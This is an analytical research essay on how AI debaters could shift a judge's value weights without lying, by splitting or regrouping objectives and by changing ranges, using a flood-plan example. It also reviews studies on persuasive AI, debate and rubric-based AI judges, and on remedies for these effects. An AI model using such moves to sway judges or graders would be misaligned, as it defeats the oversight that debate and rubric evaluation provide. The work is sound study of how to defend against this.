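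Something similar can happen when the audience is human. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. In one condition, the model produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Selecting replies only for persuasion made conversations with open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

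No study has shown that a debater trained to win would learn to split objectives or change ranges, so that step is still conjecture. It is even less certain whether an opponent would undo the effect.

### The moves

Either side can use any of the moves in the table, but the example lines are ones Plan B's debater might say. The last two columns show what Plan B's better protection is worth under the judge's weights, in millions, before and after each move. Plan B costs 40 million more than Plan A, so it wins when this figure is above 40.

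| Move | What Plan B's debater might say | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split one's own objective | "Plan B protects people's lives, and it protects their homes." | 37 | 52 |
| Group the opponent's objective with another | "We have safety to consider, and then the burdens on the budget and the river." | 37 | 53 |
| Raise one's own objective to the top level | "The town has three things to weigh: cost, safety and the river." | 26 | 37 |
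| Widen the range of the opponent's objective | "The engineers also drew up a plan that costs 300 million." | 35 | 175 |
| Narrow the range of one's own objective | "Of these two plans, Plan A gives the least protection and Plan B the most." | 35 | 70 |

The first three rows use the halfway rule. The last two assume that the judge doesn't adjust the weights at all, so they show the largest effect under-adjustment could have. The row on narrowing also assumes that the safety scale was originally twice as long as the difference between the two plans.

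Raising safety to the top level takes it out of the benefits branch, where it shared a heading with nature, and returns the judge to a flat list in which Plan A is still slightly ahead. This alone doesn't win the debate, but it makes grouping easier, because safety now has its own heading and the debater only has to put cost and nature together under another one.

If the judge adjusts too little, a debater gains by widening the range of the opponent's objective and narrowing the range of their own. These are the least dependable moves, because experiments on choices made without stated weights gave conflicting results about which side a wider range favours.

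### Why a fact-check would miss them

Every line in the table can be true, and a fact-checker could confirm that Plan B protects homes, that the engineers drew up a third plan and that Plan A gives less protection. But the judge would now give up a different amount of money for safety, and that amount appears nowhere in the transcript. The 2018 proposal for AI debate relied on lies being harder to tell than to refute, but here the opponent has no lie to refute.

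Fact-checking would still be useful in a debate like this, because persuasive models can make inaccurate claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling another model to make things up increased the share of inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Removing every false claim from a debate might therefore leave most of its persuasive effect.

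### When the opponent answers in kind

The obvious reply is that Plan A's debater can split cost just as Plan B's debater split safety. Suppose one debater divides safety into lives and homes, and the other divides cost into construction and upkeep. The list now has five items, so an equal share is 0.20. Under the halfway rule,

cost = ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.400

safety = ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.375

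nature = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.225.

Plan A wins again, by about 0.51 to 0.49. The better protection is worth 37.5 million, almost exactly what it was worth before any objectives were split, so the reply has worked for the choice between cost and safety.

However, nature's weight has fallen from 0.292 to 0.225. Neither debater has a reason to object, because the two plans affect the river's wildlife equally. The fall matters if the judge uses these new weights for another choice. Suppose the town could add river works to either plan for 12 million, which would move nature from the middle of its scale to the top. The works are worth 12.5 million under the judge's considered weights, so the town should build them. After both splits, they are worth only 11.25 million, so the town would turn them down.

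In this example, the two splits bring nature's weight closer to its considered weight of 0.25, because the flat list had given it too much. Further splitting moves it away again. If both debaters divide their objectives into three parts, nature's weight drops to 0.196, and as the number of parts grows it would approach 0.125, half its considered weight.

The debaters have an incentive to keep splitting objectives. Instead of splitting cost, Plan A's debater could point out that "safety" had always included homes. If the judge agrees and goes back to three items, cost leads safety by 0.025, the same lead it gets from splitting cost in two. But if the debater splits cost into three parts while safety has two, the lead grows to 0.108. Under this rule, a debater who only wants to win gains more by splitting further than by correcting the description. A judge may eventually lose patience with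 a long list, but by then objectives that nobody is defending could already have lost weight.

Answering a range change with another range change has the opposite side effect. Suppose the judge never adjusts the weights, and the 300 million plan has made the cost range five times as wide. Plan A's debater replies by describing protection so poor that the safety range also becomes five times as wide. The better protection is again worth 35 million, and Plan A wins by 0.805 to 0.795. But nature's range hasn't changed, so moving nature from the bottom of its scale to the top is now worth 125 million to the judge instead of 25 million.

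### Unequal debaters and hurried judges

These replies work only if each debater can match the other, but some objectives are easier to split than others, so two equally skilled debaters can have unequal chances. Safety divides naturally into lives, homes and roads, but if cost is split into construction and upkeep, the judge may soon notice that both are just money. If safety has three parts and cost has two, the halfway rule gives safety a weight of 0.425 and cost 0.367, and Plan B wins by 0.53 to 0.47.

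Using the same model for both sides doesn't guarantee equal skill either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debates on subjective questions, where the debaters had no correct answer to rely on. Models were more persuasive when they defended a position that matched the views they had expressed before the debate. A model that already tends to favour safety over money may therefore argue better for Plan B than for Plan A. When the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their earlier views. Debaters that adapt to the judge like this might also present the objectives in terms the judge already likes.

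A weak opponent may not help the judge at all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in coding and logic problems, a critic improved the verdict only if it was better at recognising correct answers than the judge alone. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made no difference. They do not claim that these results apply to questions whose answers are harder to check. If judgments about values work in the same way, an opponent in the flood plan debate would need to notice a change in the description that the judge has missed, and explaining it only in a late reply may not help much.

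It seems plausible that hurried judges stay closer to equal shares, because they have less chance to adjust. If so, splitting an objective shifts their weights more. Under the anchoring rule, splitting safety in two adds 0.083 to its weight when the pull towards equal shares is 0.5, and 0.133 when the pull is 0.8. Widening the cost range could backfire with hurried judges, though, given the focusing effect among hurried participants in the work-contract experiment.

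### Experiments with human judges

A search of published work found no experiment that splits an objective or changes a range in an AI debate and measures the effect on the verdict. The closest test changed the style of the arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the story's facts. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four weaknesses: anchoring on early information, a preference for long arguments, a tendency to overlook fallacies, and trust in jargon.

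On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles had a statistically reliable effect by itself. Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points. They also included an extra supporting reason, which makes this style the most similar of the four to splitting an objective.

The result shows that a debater can gain votes without departing from the facts. But Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how an opponent would respond to the new style. They also kept only debates in which the rewriting had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so an arbitrary rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. They told the models which styles to use, so the experiment doesn't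 test whether training would produce those styles.

Recognising the style may help judges resist it. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the side with the rewritten arguments chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

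Participants also chose the rewritten side more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%), which suggests that people may hold on to the first description of a decision they hear. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports a bias towards the second debater instead, so it isn't clear which side the speaking order would favour in the flood debate.

Other experiments show that an opposing debater protects judges from some one-sided persuasion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge disputed claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AI systems debated, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% when a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time. Among people with mainstream views, the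 single adviser turned a correct judgment into an incorrect one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Carro and colleagues also found that debate improved accuracy while a single adviser did not.

These results suggest that an opponent can counter a debater's influence. But the claims being debated were true or false, and the debaters in the COVID-19 study could cite sources against each other. An opponent who objects that "lives and homes" is just another name for safety has no source to cite and can only ask the judge to reconsider.

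Hackenburg and colleagues studied questions closer to the flood decision, because political disagreements often concern values. However, their participants heard only one side, and the researchers measured agreement with a political statement rather than the weight given to a value. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. This is some evidence against the idea that a debater would win by redescribing what is at stake.

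Splitting is more like the strategy that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A debater who learns to give more facts will mention drowned residents, flooded homes and closed roads separately, and so will split safety without having learned splitting as a strategy. Some of the extra persuasion would then come from information the judge needed, and some perhaps only from the longer list. An experiment that measures only the change in opinion can't separate these two effects.

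### Value appeals in AI-written debates

AI-written debates appeal to more values than human ones, even when the AI hasn't been trained to win. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 debates from Chinese competitions with debates that five AI systems wrote on the same topics. An AI annotator recorded how much each argument appealed to ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. On average, the human debates covered 4.9 of these values and the AI debates covered between 5.4 and 5.6.

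The AI systems spread their appeals more widely across values than human speakers did, and the difference was much larger within a single speech than over a whole debate. Li and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is 0 when a speech appeals to only one value. Single speeches averaged 1.25 for humans and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the AI systems. Over whole debates, the figures were 1.65 for humans and 1.71 to 1.76 for the AI systems. In a debate about whether love is a necessity, for example, the human speakers mostly appealed to care for others and to universal concerns such as equality, while one AI system also appealed to pleasure, achievement, security and several other values.

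Li and colleagues then asked 120 members of university debate teams to judge the debates without knowing who had written them. The best-rated AI debates scored 6.0 out of 7 for the clarity of their values, slightly higher than the 5.8 for human debates. But when the judges compared a human debate with an AI debate on the same topic, they judged the human one more focused 74% of the time.

A judge who gives some weight to every value that comes up would spread their weight more thinly after an AI debate. Li and colleagues did not measure whether this happens, or whether appealing to a wider range of values wins debates. Their measure would also not detect safety being split into lives and homes, since both would probably count as security. It would detect a debater adding the town's traditions to the case for Plan B, but that introduces a new objective and may be a legitimate argument. To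 detect splitting, a researcher would have to count how many parts each debater names under the same objective.

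## Split criteria and framing in AI judges

Splitting safety into lives and homes can change an AI judge's verdict even if the model has no bias. Many AI judges are language models that work from a rubric, a list of criteria whose scores are combined by a formula. If every line on the list counts equally, an objective that takes up three lines gets three times the weight of an objective that takes up one.

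### The arithmetic of a rubric

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that sends a language model a separate request for each criterion. In the simplest version, the model judges whether a response meets the criterion (1) or not (0). The software multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. This is the additive value model, with the language model supplying the scores.

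Scoring each criterion in a separate request stops the model's opinion on one from influencing its score on the next, but it also means the model doesn't have to consider whether the criteria overlap.

According to Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, rubric judges typically weight all criteria equally, so each of *K* criteria has a share of 1/*K*. If someone splits one criterion into *m* parts, the list has *K* + *m* − 1 items, and the parts together have a share of

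*m* / (*K* + *m* − 1).

If all criteria are weighted equally, splitting one of five into three raises its combined share of the total weight from 20% to 43% and lowers each of the other four from 20% to 14%. The increase is fewer percentage points in longer lists. With 14 criteria, splitting one into three raises its share from 7% to 19%.

The increase is the same as in the earlier formula for a judge who starts from equal shares, with the pull *a* set to 1, because an equally weighted rubric doesn't adjust those shares. If the flood judge gave equal weight to cost, safety and nature, the two plans would tie at 0.5. Splitting safety into lives and homes would make Plan B win by 0.625 to 0.375.

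Even in a rubric with unequal weights, splitting an item increases its share of the total weight unless the rubric's author divides the original weight among the parts. If an item has weight *w* in a list with total weight *W*, and each of its *m* parts keeps the weight *w*, their combined share is *mw* / (*W* + (*m* − 1)*w*). Splitting doesn't always favour one side. If Plan A protected homes better and Plan B protected lives better, each plan would gain one of the new items.

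### Flat lists and trees

Arranging criteria in a tree can keep a criterion's total weight fixed when it is split. If each of five original criteria keeps 20% and the software divides that equally among its parts, a criterion split into three gives each part about 6.7%. The choice of top-level criteria then matters more, as it does when people weight objectives from the top down.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, compared the two ways of adding up scores. They took 1,500 cases with criteria written by experts and grouped the criteria into trees by hand. They kept the criteria and the model's judgments the same and changed only how the scores were combined. A model had also given each criterion an importance score from 1 to 5.

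With one model as judge, the flat list agreed with the preferred response in 73.2% of cases and the tree in 72.6%. With another, the figures were 73.0% and 71.3%. The tree gave no advantage, but these averages don't show how much the weights moved. Two methods can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on many cases, as long as each is right in about half of the disagreements. Qian and colleagues also did not test what a debater would do, which is to add parts to one criterion and leave the others alone.

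Trees were more useful for writing criteria than for deciding which ones to check. Rubrics that a model built as a tree covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria, compared with 52.2% for a single flat list. Much of this gain came from the extra requests a tree needs, since flat lists averaged 56.8% when the model had as many attempts. When the model used the tree to decide what to check, it skipped all the criteria in any branch it wrongly judged to be fine.

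### Reducing the weight of overlapping criteria

Some rubrics count the same thing more than once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one response explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours, while another makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. With equal weights, the second response wins even though it is less informative.

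Yang and colleagues compared several ways of weighting criteria on six sets of paired responses with known preferences. On average, using equal weights identified the preferred response 73.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for weights a model stated directly and 75.7% for their own method. In their method, a model judges which criterion matters more in every pair of criteria, and they calculate weights from its answers much as in the analytic hierarchy process. They use the same ratio for every pair with a clear winner, so the model doesn't have to judge how much more one criterion matters.

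This method doesn't specifically correct for overlap. In the list with four whole criteria and three parts of a fifth, the parts still have 43% of the weight if the model rates every pair equally important. If it rates each whole criterion more important than each part and the fixed ratio is 2, the parts have 3/11 of the weight, or 27%. Only a ratio of 3 would restore the original 20%. Yang and colleagues choose one ratio for an entire benchmark, so it can't correct the weights for every split.

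Another approach looks for criteria whose scores rise and fall together. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, transform the scores to remove the correlations between them and then weight the transformed scores equally. Suppose all seven criteria vary equally, the three parts have a correlation of *r* with each other, and no other criteria are correlated. The three parts then have a total share of

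3 / (3 + 4√(1 + 2*r*)).

This gives 43% when *r* is 0, 35% when it is 0.5, and about 30% as it approaches 1. So even when the parts are nearly identical, the method removes only slightly more than half of the increase.

Criteria can also be correlated without overlapping. Taller flood walls protect both lives and homes, so plans that do well on one often do well on the other. If a town cares about each separately, it would be wrong to reduce their combined weight just because they are correlated.

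Results for this method are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 74.7%, the highest average among the existing methods. When Qian and colleagues applied it to their flat lists, accuracy fell by 1.0 point with one judge and rose by 0.3 with the other. Their lists already had importance scores, which may have left less to correct.

Deleting repeated criteria is one way to stop them from counting more than once. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes criteria from the viewpoint of several roles. The system removes exact duplicates for this reason but keeps criteria that are merely similar. If several roles independently raise a similar concern, that may be a sign that it matters. This argument is much weaker in a debate, where one debater can write all the similar criteria.

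Checking a rubric's wording may not reveal badly placed weight. In a test reported in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), moving weight away from the core criteria left 16 of 17 measures of rubric quality unchanged. Rubrics written by people can also have badly placed weight without deliberate tampering. In 10 of 48 such rubrics, the criteria with more weight tended to be the ones a panel rated less necessary.

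### What the criteria ask for

The choice of criteria can matter far more than the choice of judge model. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had models grade 72 security reports, of which 24 were correct and 48 contained a planted flaw. The judges passed 96% of the correct reports when they used handwritten checklists, but only 4% when they used checklists that a model had written for the same task. This was mostly because the model-written checklists required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. With the same checklist, three judge models gave results within a few points of each other.

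In these tests, a report had to pass every check, so the share formula doesn't apply. Splitting a check into parts that together test the same thing wouldn't change a perfect judge's verdicts, but it gives an imperfect judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct reports on each check, and these mistakes are independent, a correct report passes one check 95% of the time, all of three checks 86% of the time and all of ten checks 60% of the time. With one of the model-written rubrics, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

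Asgari and colleagues also calculated how much each check contributed to a report's failure by dividing the responsibility equally among the checks the report failed. Splitting affects this calculation too. If a report fails two checks, each accounts for half of the failure. If someone splits one of those checks into three and the report fails all three parts, the parts together account for three quarters.

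Asking a model to improve a rubric can make the rubric too strict. When Asgari and colleagues had a model review a handwritten rubric for gaps and ambiguity, it added so many requirements that the pass rate for correct reports fell from 97% to 6%. Earlier research they cite found that small edits to a rubric can shift a judge's preferences.

### More detail and more agreement

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether more detailed rubrics bring judges closer together. Five models from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies under six versions of each rubric, in almost 130,000 requests. One version presented the original rubric as a list of smaller criteria, but the judges still gave one overall score for each quality, so they had to combine the items themselves.

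Han and Kim measured the judges' consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On its own, listing the smaller criteria slightly lowered alpha, from 0.577 to 0.556 for news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 for medical conversations.

When another model rewrote the rubric items that the judges had disagreed about most, their agreement on the summaries was 0.069 higher than with the original rubric (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting randomly chosen other items had almost no effect. But the judges did not move closer to the human experts, so a panel of models can agree on a reading of a rubric that people did not intend. Neither kind of agreement clearly improved for medical conversations or chat replies.

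### When the model weighs the criteria itself

A model that picks a winner has to combine the criteria itself, and some models appear to do this by counting how many criteria each response wins. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria, or that the two were equal. They instructed the models to pick a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly banned deciding by majority.

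All six models answered correctly when one response was better or equal on every criterion. When each response had some advantage, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases, depending on the model. Pan, Xia and colleagues then swapped the labels to see which choices depended on the order of the responses. In 577 instances a model chose the same response both times, and it was always the one that was better on more criteria. When each response was better on the same number of criteria, no model chose the same one both times.

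If a judge counts how many criteria each response wins, splitting a criterion gives it more weight. A response that loses by two criteria to one would win by three to two if its one advantage were split into three criteria. Pan, Xia and colleagues did not test splitting. They also found far fewer violations in models that reasoned before answering. Three such models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

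Reasoning could not make up for a missing trade-off rule in the rubric, though. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, followed the strict rule perfectly when it read the responses itself. Without a rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations with conflicting criteria, and 119 of those answers did not state the assumption about the criteria that decided the result.

Researchers can also work out a model's weights from its choices. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights on 87 attributes to the verdicts of each of 19 model judges. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares how much each attribute influenced models' hotel choices with how often the models mentioned it as a reason. The two broadly agreed, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons.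 A judge's explanation may therefore leave out an effect of how the options were presented.

The length of a description may have a similar effect. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), every model valued access to a club more highly than people did. The paper suggests that the long description of the club may have made it seem more important, but does not test a shorter one.

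None of these studies asked a model to weight an objective as a whole and then in parts, or to weight it again after its range had changed. Models may handle such questions poorly. *CritLens* (2026) reports that only 57.3% of the sets of importance comparisons that models produced met its standard for consistency. Asking a model to rate a criterion's importance from 1 to 5 also resembles direct rating, the method with which people adjusted least to ranges. A yes-or-no criterion does make its range clear, since the weight covers the difference between failing and passing.

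Fixed scoring levels, like a global scale, also avoid part of the range problem. In a Korean essay rubric that *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) analyses, one criterion gives either 0 or 5 points, and 70 of 72 LLM ratings were 5. The criterion can keep the same points and weight yet do almost nothing to separate those ratings.

Splitting can also affect a model's probability judgments. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), two models separately judged the probability of each of three labels, exactly one of which had to apply. The three probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14 for one model and 0.71 for the other. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) finds that merging or regrouping the possible answers also changes the probabilities models give when judging images. These results don't show what would happen to value weights, and the two models in the first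 study erred in opposite directions.

### Framing without splitting

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their decisions when the wording changes but the facts do not. They collected 24,070 scenarios from law, medicine, moral dilemmas and conflicts between personal roles, each with two options. After a model chose one option, they rewrote the scenario or the options to favour the other.

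The rewriting took three forms. One told the story in terms of values that supported the rejected option. Another stressed that option's immediate effects and the chosen option's distant ones. The third described the rejected option more vividly. On average, models changed their decision in 28.6% of cases. Because models also react to harmless changes in wording, Hwang and colleagues measured how often an ordinary paraphrase also changed the decision.

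| Change in wording | Decisions changed by framing | Decisions changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values that favour the rejected option | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Immediate against distant effects | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid description | 9–17% | 11–19% |

The ranges cover averages for three fairly small models, and Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger models and closed ones. Appealing to values had by far the largest effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Vividness had no effect beyond a paraphrase, which is some evidence that salience would not explain how these models respond to a split criterion. However, splitting a criterion also makes the list longer, and the experiment did not vary the list's length.

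Some rewrites may have changed more than the framing. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became a contested idea that raises an open debate. A reader could reasonably take the new description as evidence that the post is less harmful. A separate model gave the rewrites high scores for preserving the facts, but a judge might still draw different conclusions from them.

Simple instructions meant to make decisions more stable did not reduce the effect and sometimes increased it. Hwang and colleagues reduced it by altering the model's internal calculations, which requires access to them.

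### Fresh starts and shared errors

A person who has weighted safety as a single objective may remember that answer when later asked to weight lives and homes separately. A model can answer each question in a new session, with no memory of the other, so researchers can compare the two descriptions using the same judge. Experiments with people often have to either question the same people twice or use separate groups.

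The sessions also have to be separate in practice. In *Judged in Company* (2026), models judged several items in one request. Regrouping the items changed 11% to 22% of decisions when the models judged harm or graded answers, while changes such as rewording the instructions affected 4% to 8%. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also finds that a model's preferences depend heavily on the context in which someone uses it. Starting a new session removes the earlier answers, but the new session still has its own context.

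Each description needs several fresh answers, because some models give different answers to the same question. In Han and Kim's study, disagreement between repeated runs was close to zero for one judge and much higher for another. Averaging many answers reduces this random variation, but not an error that every run shares. If a split raises safety's weight by 0.08 in every copy of a model, it also raises the average of a thousand copies by 0.08. People respond to a split in different directions, so part of the effect can cancel out in a group.

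Using different models helps only with errors they don't share. Three models that apply the same equally weighted rubric will all give the split criterion 43% of the weight. Models that combine the criteria themselves may still share habits, such as the preference for majorities. Han and Kim found that three models from one company agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did, although differences in size may explain part of this.

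Shared errors would also make a model judge easier to exploit in training. If a debater trains against the same judge in every round, a description that shifts the judge's value weights once will probably do so again, and the debater can learn to rely on it.

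## Eliciting weights so that descriptions matter less

A debater can exploit the wording of objectives only if the judge hears it before settling on weights. A debate designer can try to prevent this by warning the judge, asking better questions, correcting the judge's answers or fixing the objectives before anyone speaks. Most of these remedies require the judge to state weights or trade-off rates instead of just picking a plan. That is risky, because the evidence of range insensitivity is strongest for people who state weights, and a badly worded question could do more harm than asking only for a verdict.

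### Warning and training the judge

The easiest remedy is to explain the effects and ask judges to avoid them. Hämäläinen and Alaja tested whether instruction and training could prevent the splitting effect in their experiment on regulating a system of lakes and rivers. *Structuring Effects in Environmental Decision Models*, a master's thesis that Hämäläinen supervised, describes what appears to be the same experiment, on Päijänne, Finland's second-largest lake. Finland has regulated the lake since 1964, originally to produce more hydropower and reduce flood damage to farms, according to *The use of a web-based multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA)*, a case study from IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel. Public interest in recreation and the environment later led researchers to re-evaluate the policy.

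The participants were university students and residents of Asikkala, a municipality on the lake's shore. In interviews, they used a spreadsheet to weight value trees that divided the environmental and economic objectives in different ways. Even after the instruction, nearly all the residents weighted each group of attributes in proportion to its size, so the instruction can't have helped them much. The splitting effect was equally large whether the tree split the environmental or the economic objectives. Most students showed little or no splitting effect.

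The students may have done better because they are more used to calculating, so their results don't prove that instruction works for students. In the thesis, most participants got similar results from the two trees in their interviews, so the extra weight may not often have changed which policy they favoured.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is hope in attribute weighting*, were more optimistic. They repeated the original experiments on splitting and ranges to see whether learning the weighting method would help, and found that people who understood the method and knew about the biases could be less biased. But the groups were small, and Pöyhönen calls the results "very preliminary". Marttunen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence both that education reduces range insensitivity and that the splitting bias persists when people are told to avoid it. If so, training may help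 more with ranges than with splitting, and the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

A plausible reason is that a judge can learn that a range twice as wide needs twice the weight, and apply that rule whenever a range changes. No similar rule helps a judge who sees only a list with lives and homes on separate lines, because nothing in the list shows that they used to be one item. People in these experiments at least weighted more than one tree, while most debate judges would see only one.

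How well training works also depends on the judge's interest. *Eliciting Citizens’ Preferences to Support Decision-Making about Wastewater Management* describes an online survey that used game elements to engage the public. The game elements had less effect than the designers expected, although participants learned some facts about the subject.

### Asking what the judge would give up

Another remedy is to put the range in the question, though showing it may not be enough. Pöyhönen compared two versions of the analytic hierarchy process that differed only in whether they displayed the ranges, and found no clear difference between the weights, partly because of how the experiment was designed. In Fischer's experiments, swing weighting and trade-off questions, which make the judge compare specific improvements, raised the range sensitivity index from 0.12 to more than 0.6.

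Trade-off questions may also reduce the effect of splitting objectives. When a judge divides 100 points among the objectives, every new item takes points from the others. If the judge instead says how many million the town should pay for Plan B's protection, there is no fixed total to divide, so a longer list doesn't automatically make cost less important. The judge could still overprice the parts, for example by valuing lives at 25 million and homes at 20 million but both together at 35 million. To avoid this, the designer can ask for the price of the whole first.

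The judge doesn't always need to give an exact figure. In preference programming, a method that Pöyhönen tested with groups, people state an interval for each judgment and narrow it until one option is clearly better. If the flood judge says the better protection is worth between 25 and 38 million, and Plan B costs 40 million more than Plan A, then Plan A is better and no more questions are needed. A description that moves the judge's best guess from 31 to 36 million doesn't change the verdict, though it could if it also moved the ends of the interval.

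### Biases in trade-off questions

Better questions introduce other biases. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, 336 participants considered apartments with rents from 600 to 1,500 euros, commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres and shops 100 to 500 metres away. Each person answered some trade-off questions that used their most important attribute, usually rent, as the standard of comparison, and others that used their least important one.

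If rent is the standard, the participant starts from the highest rent and lowers it until the saving is worth as much as the shortest commute. Someone who stops too soon understates the value of the commute. If distance to the shops is the standard, the participant starts from the longest commute and shortens it until the gain is worth as much as having the shops nearby. Someone who stops too soon now overstates the value of the commute, because they have matched a small part of the commute range to the whole shopping range. The average weights moved as this explanation predicts.

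| Standard of comparison | Most important attribute | Middle attribute | Least important attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both combined | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The ratio of the middle weight to the top weight is about 30% higher in the second row than in the first. Safety is the middle objective in the flood decision. An increase half that size would raise the value of the better protection from 35 million to just over 40 million, enough for Plan B to win.

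The last row shows the remedy that Sun and colleagues tested, the best–worst trade-off method. It calculates the weights that best fit the answers to both kinds of question, in the hope that the opposite errors will cancel out. One participant's answers about rent implied that being near the shops was worth 60% as much as a short commute, but when the participant compared the two directly, the figure was 50%. From these answers, the method calculated a compromise of 54%.

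Sun and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the bias. This is likely but not certain, because nobody knows the participants' true weights and the method calculates its weights from the same answers. A compromise between two sets of answers will normally fall between them, whether or not the true weights do. With three attributes, the calculation also always gives the least important one the same weight as in the second row, so that result is not evidence for or against the method's accuracy.

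The differences are large enough to matter for decisions. Sun and colleagues used each person's weights to rank sets of five simulated apartments, none of which was better than another on every attribute. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between the rankings from the two kinds of question averaged 0.69. Rankings from the combined weights agreed more closely with those from each kind of question, at 0.81 and 0.87.

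The remedy requires 2*N* − 3 comparisons for *N* attributes instead of *N* − 1, so ten attributes require 17 instead of nine. The questions are also hard. Of the 440 people recruited, 36 didn't finish, and Sun and colleagues excluded another 68 because their answers fell outside the stated ranges or were identical where they should have differed. The questionnaire also included a second problem, which may have caused some of these failures.

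Changing the starting point may be an easier solution. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, an earlier experiment by the same team with 320 people, the starting number affected how people scored the levels of an attribute. Adding an opposite starting point or removing the original one reduced the effect.

### Letting biases offset each other

*On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases* (Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, 2020) extends the idea of cancelling errors to a whole series of questions. The analyst arranges the questions so that the errors don't all favour the same option. The judge doesn't have to resist any bias, and nobody adjusts the answers afterwards.

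They tested this on Even Swaps, a procedure that needs no weights. The judge changes an option on one attribute and compensates for the change on another, until the options differ on only one attribute. In the flood decision, the judge could lower Plan B's protection to Plan A's level and cut its cost by 35 million to compensate. The plans then differ only in cost. Plan A is better because it costs 100 million, while the revised Plan B costs 105 million.

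However, people tend to give extra weight to whatever they are losing. If a loss gets 1.2 times its usual weight, a judge who imagines losing the better protection will ask for a cut of 42 million. The revised Plan B then costs 98 million and wins. If the same judge imagines paying more to gain the protection, the money is the loss, so the judge will pay only about 29 million and Plan A wins by a wide margin. Each debater can benefit from this without lying, Plan B's by talking about the protection the town would lose and Plan A's by talking about the money.

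One of Lahtinen and colleagues' techniques is to compare every option with an imaginary one in the middle, so that each involves some losses and some gains. Another is to change which option is the reference point. People tend to give extra weight to the attribute they use as a measuring stick, so a third technique is to measure everything in an attribute on which all the options are equal. If three apartments are all an hour from work, for example, the judge can express differences in rent and size as minutes of commuting, and the extra weight on commuting favors none of the apartments.

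The last technique is to drop the weakest options partway through and start again, which could help with range insensitivity. The 300 million flood plan can't win under either the old weights or the fully adjusted ones. Once the judge drops it, the cost range shrinks back to 40 million, and a judge who never changed the old weights has the right ones again. But a judge who had raised the weight of cost to 0.60 needs to lower it again, or they would value the better protection at only about 16 million.

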